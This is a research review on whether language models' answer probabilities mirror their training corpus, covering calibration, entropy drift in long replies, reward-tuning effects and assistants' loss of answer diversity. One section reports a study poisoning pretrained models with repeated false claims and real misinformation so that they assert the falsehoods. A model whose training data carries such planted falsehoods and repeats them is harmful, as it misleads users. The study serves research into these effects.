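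Krestnikov's share avoids this weakness, but it leaves out any probability that falls outside the list of possible solutions. Suppose a model gives correct solutions 50 percent and errors the other 50, but 15 of those 50 points go to errors that the program could never have written. The correct solution's share is then 50/85, or about 59 percent, even though the model has no preference for truth. Models tend to put probability on impossible continuations when the real ones are varied, as Zucchet and colleagues found with word pairs, so random errors might lose more probability this way than a single false rule. Krestnikov acknowledges that the calibration on correct text doesn't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions. Measuring the total probability of the correct solution would help settle the question.

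The narrower reading therefore fits the evidence better. It explains the single false rule, the predictable errors and the mislabeled cats, though not the exception with the one-entry table. It also suggests that training offers little protection against the false claims that matter most, because popular misconceptions, rumors and propaganda repeat the same claim, much like a consistent false rule. Typing errors and misremembered dates are scattered, so they may lose some probability to the correct version.

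Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested the effect of consistent falsehoods on eight pretrained models with up to 48 billion parameters. They trained each model further on text that included 1,000 statements of each false claim, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. Afterwards, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. The original pretraining text almost certainly named Paris as the capital far more than 1,000 times, so the later text influenced the models more than its share of all the training text would predict.

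Tian and Rizoiu also had the models play games in which they answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule picked a capital from the answers. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. So a false claim can dominate a model's direct answers but have much less effect on decisions that depend on the same fact.

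Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020. Facebook posts had claimed that police arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on text in which these posts made up less than 2 percent of the tokens, a model claimed that police had made arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers responded to prompts that didn't mention arson. The models often repeated the claim of arson arrests without the inflated number, and training on posts with the misleading wording produced the claim even when Tian and Rizoiu changed the number in them to 24.

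## From next tokens to whole answers and assistants

Most of the measurements so far concern a single next token or a fixed string. Chatbot users read whole answers, which the model could have worded in many ways, and the model is usually an assistant rather than a base model. Either difference could mean that the answers don't reflect corpus frequencies.

### One answer, many wordings

A model that matches the corpus at every token also matches it for whole texts. The probability of a two-token reply is the product of two shares:

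P(reply) = [count(question, token 1) / count(question)] × [count(question, token 1, token 2) / count(question, token 1)]

The count in the middle cancels, leaving the fraction of occurrences of the question that are followed by the whole reply. The same cancellation works for replies of any length.

This is still the share of one exact text, and most answers have many. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The share of an answer is the sum over all its wordings:

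P(answer) = Σ P(text), over every text that expresses the answer

Suppose a poor model gives these probabilities:

| Text | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0.30 | Lyon |
| "Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.20 | Paris |

The answer Paris has 70 percent of the probability in total, but the most likely single text is "Lyon". A program that always picks the most probable token would answer "Lyon", and a researcher who compared only the probabilities of "Lyon" and "Paris" as the next token would also find "Lyon" more probable.

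Answer length also matters because a model loses a little probability to impossible continuations at each token, and these losses add up over a sentence. The model therefore slightly underestimates the probability of an answer that people usually give in a full sentence, relative to one they give in a word.

A user can observe the shares only by sampling many replies at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and grouping them by meaning. Other temperatures distort the shares. At temperature 0.5, one-token answers with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent would come up about 91, 7 and 2 percent of the time. Even at temperature 1 the estimate is rough. With 50 samples, the estimate of a 70 percent share has a standard error of about 6 points.

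### Calibrated but wrong in every context

Few questions recur often enough in a corpus for anyone to count the answers, so researchers usually test calibration instead, which is a weaker property. Suppose an answer has a share of 60 percent in half of the contexts and 80 percent in the other half, and a model gives it 70 percent in all of them. Of the predictions made at 70 percent, 70 percent come true, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it is 10 points off in every context.

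The mistake raises the model's average loss by 0.024 nats per prediction, so training would tend to correct it if the model could tell the two kinds of context apart. A model that matched the share in every context would be calibrated on that text, but the example shows that a model can be calibrated without doing so.

Neither property guarantees that a model's answers are true. A model can be calibrated in predicting what the next writer will claim and still assign high probability to a popular misconception. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect their results to hold on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

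### Sampling fifty answers and grouping them

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the calibration of base models extends from tokens to answers. They used four sets of questions, two on mathematics and two on general knowledge, and put five worked examples before each question. They sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. For the mathematics questions, a program mostly extracted the final result. In the other cases, another language model reduced each reply to a short answer and merged equivalent ones. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, and checked whether these confidences matched how often the answers were right.

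They have no obvious reason to match, since the loss scores tokens and has no term for meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the match by proposing that a miscalibrated model would leave an easy reduction in loss unused. Suppose a model is right only 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent. In those cases, it could lower the probabilities of all wordings of its top answer until they add up to 60 percent, and raise all other probabilities in proportion. This would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per question.

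The difficulty is that the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris", "It's Paris" and the full sentence all less likely, it has to adjust the first token, before it has settled on a wording. It can do so only if it can already predict how likely it is to end up at Paris. The argument has three steps, and only one has a complete proof:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss | Full proof |
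| Pretraining leaves no easily learned reduction in loss unused | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker, related result |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own spread of answers in advance | Proof that a small addition to the model could compute the adjustment, but not that training would find it |

The experiments support the whole argument. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence, and the small ones were as well calibrated as the large ones.

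Step-by-step reasoning made the models poorly calibrated on mathematics. This is consistent with the argument, because a model can't predict its answer before it has done the working. On grade-school problems, the base models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more frequent than the next most common among the 50 samples.

In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Across five model sizes and three styles of reply, models whose answers were hard to predict this way tended to be badly calibrated.

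Many assistants were miscalibrated too, mostly through overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and the version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with the cross-entropy loss, were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on pairs of better and worse responses was not.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for the poll reading. It shows that base models give meaningful probabilities to whole answers, even though each answer can be worded in many ways. But the test covers only the most common answer, so a model could pass it and still put the second and third in the wrong order. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration of the full distribution too strong a property to expect. The test also compares answers with an answer key, on questions where most writers probably agree with the key, so it can't show whether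 the model gives a disputed answer the same share it has in the corpus.

### Errors build up in long replies

During pretraining, every context comes from the corpus, but a model writing a long reply has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. An odd word makes the context unfamiliar, so the model spreads probability over more words and becomes more likely to produce another odd one.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured GPT-2's perplexity on human text at 23.7, as if it were choosing among about 24 equally likely words at each step. The corresponding figure for text it had generated itself was 61.2. They also proved that, in the worst case, a small average error per token does little to constrain long texts.

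Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 72 billion parameters from four families. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the models' loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own text rose steadily above it.

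The gap shrinks slowly as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. A model ten times as large therefore has a gap about 11 percent smaller on prose and 50 percent smaller on code. Newer model families do somewhat better, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code.

Cao and colleagues trace the difference to rare words. In their simplified account, a model goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the token at rank r falls as 1/r^α, the chance of producing such a token falls with the number of training tokens m as

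m^(1/α − 1)

For the two collections of prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, and more text keeps bringing in new rare words. For code, α is 1.5 and the predicted exponent is −0.33, near the measured one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

Assistants nevertheless write long, coherent replies. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers the entropy of generated text. In the largest models, the entropy falls below the loss on human text. Lowering the temperature also reduces the entropy. Both remedies increase the loss on human text, and with it the KL divergence from human text that pretraining minimizes.

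The trade-off is avoidable in principle. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could bring the entropy down to the loss without raising the loss, if other models can predict how much entropy would follow each possible next token. The procedure would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so nobody could use it in practice.

### How text continues, what to answer, what will happen

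Users of an assistant may want it to move away from human text. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish three possible targets for a model's probabilities and use a biased coin to show how they differ.

Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but it lands heads in 80 percent of the sentences written about it because writers tend to favor heads. A model that continues text correctly gives heads a probability of 80 percent. Wagner and Abend call this the completion distribution, which is the one the poll reading is about. The event distribution gives heads its actual chance of 60 percent. The response distribution covers replies to someone who asks for a prediction. The best reply is "heads" every time, because always giving the most likely answer is right more often than sampling.

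The completion and event distributions can differ because people leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models overestimate how often bananas are green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The completion and response distributions differ even on settled facts. If a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, an assistant that sampled its answers in proportion to people's beliefs would tell one user in ten that it is flat, perhaps with complete confidence.

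The wording of a prompt can change a model's target. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a probability equal to its share of the continuations in the corpus. If a user instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most common continuation, the correct reply is "are" every time. Even for a base model, it may be correct to concentrate probability on the best answer after a question, because the people who answer questions in its corpus were mostly trying to give that answer.

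On this view, much of the research that finds assistants badly calibrated applies the wrong standard, since an assistant should give the most likely answer every time, however uncertain that answer is. This defense is fair, but if an assistant behaves this way, how often it gives an answer measures neither how common the answer is in the corpus nor how likely it is to be true.

### What rewards do to the shares

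Reinforcement learning needn't erase the corpus frequencies completely. Developers commonly maximize the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the model they started with. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent to A, B and C, and the reward is 1 for C and 0 for the others.

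| Strength of the penalty, β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 59.7% | 17.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 42.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% |

In every row, A is 3.5 times as probable as B. Answers with the same reward keep the base model's proportions, but when rewards differ, a strong enough reward outweighs those proportions. If raters liked every opinion on some question equally well, an assistant at this optimum would still give those opinions in the same proportions as the base model.

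Real assistants depart from the formula. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that nothing in the optimum favors changing the proportions among equally correct answers, yet several studies have found that models produce less varied output after such training. Without the penalty, every mixture of equally rewarded answers would score equally well, so training could drift to a single answer without losing reward.

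Test scoring also rewards guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that assigns answer A a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 on average by giving that answer and zero by saying "I don't know."

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy from 68 to 72 percent but widened the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 6 to 19 percentage points. Putting the question in the chat format that assistants normally use widened the gap further, to 22 points.

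### Assistants that give the same answer every time

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. But when asked to describe the first distribution instead of sampling from it, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30.

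They then followed OLMo-2 through its training stages. The average total variation distance between the requested distribution and the model's answers rose at each one:

| Stage | Distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After fine-tuning on example responses | 0.32 |
| After training on preferences | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.44 |

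A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining, largely on code, followed the requested distributions about as well as the base model did, while the instruction-tuned version did much worse. Additional training alone therefore doesn't explain the decline.

Fine-tuning on example responses hurt here but did little harm to calibration in the Mistral comparison. These findings are compatible because fine-tuning pulls the model towards the frequencies in its new training text, and a set of example responses contains far less disagreement than the web. A model could fit that text well and remain calibrated on trivia, yet lose the variety it learned in pretraining.

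These tests measure how well a model follows a stated distribution, which is different from reproducing one from its corpus. Opinion surveys come closer to testing the latter. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with their assistant versions on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey. In one task, the model replied freely as an interviewee many times, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. In the other, the model estimated the percentages directly. The table shows the average total variation distance from the survey results.

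| Model | Sampled replies, base | Sampled replies, assistant | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The base models' replies were closer to the survey than the assistants' replies in every comparison, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the assistants at temperature 1.5 to make their replies more varied. The assistants also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent.

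However, the base models did not predict the survey answers well. Giving each of the four options 25 percent would have produced a distance of 0.27, about the same as theirs. They did better on a measure that treats a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error. Part of the distance may arise because the survey dates from 2019 and its respondents are not the people who write the web.

Jang and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o on 100 survey questions. They had the model answer as 100 people with different backgrounds, and the pooled answers were 0.46 from the real results. When they instead made a single request for the percentages, with no invented people, the answers came within 0.22. In a smaller set of repeated calls, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 percent of the person-question pairs.

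The consistent replies that Judge Newsom received when he repeatedly asked a chatbot about "physically restrained" may not reflect settled usage, because an assistant might answer just as consistently if its base model were split 60 to 40. The repeated runs in Engel and McAdams's study have the same weakness, since post-training may have removed the disagreement that the runs were meant to measure.

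### What an assistant still carries over from its corpus

Asking an assistant for the percentages works better than sampling. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) likewise reports that the distributions models state in words are closer in shape to human opinion than their answer probabilities, which concentrate on one or two options. The strongest model that Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for percentages, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average distance of 0.14. But the stated percentages needn't match the share of each opinion in the model's training text, because the model may combine memorized survey reports with general knowledge about the groups involved.

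Assistants' judgments can still reflect corpus counts. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training text. They then had two assistant versions of Olmo 3 repeatedly judge which of two names was more popular, and turned the judgments into rankings. The 32-billion-parameter model's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the counts.

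That figure overstates the relationship. Half of the names were the rarest in the initial sample and half the most common, so a model could score well just by telling the two halves apart. Popular things also get written about more, so accurate judgments of popularity would agree with the counts anyway. The rare names are more informative because, among them, visits to a subject's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.10 with the counts, while the model's judgments had one of 0.31. Some trace of the counts themselves evidently survives post-training, though it is weak for obscure names and reflects their order, not their shares.

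A deployed assistant's answers can therefore be read as a poll of its corpus only loosely. The assistant is more likely to have learned an answer that is common in the corpus, and more likely to give it first, unless post-training rewarded something else. But how often it gives each answer doesn't match how often that answer appears in the corpus, and a minority view can disappear from its replies even if it is common in the corpus. Outsiders can't measure how much post-training has changed the leading commercial assistants, because their developers don't release the base models.
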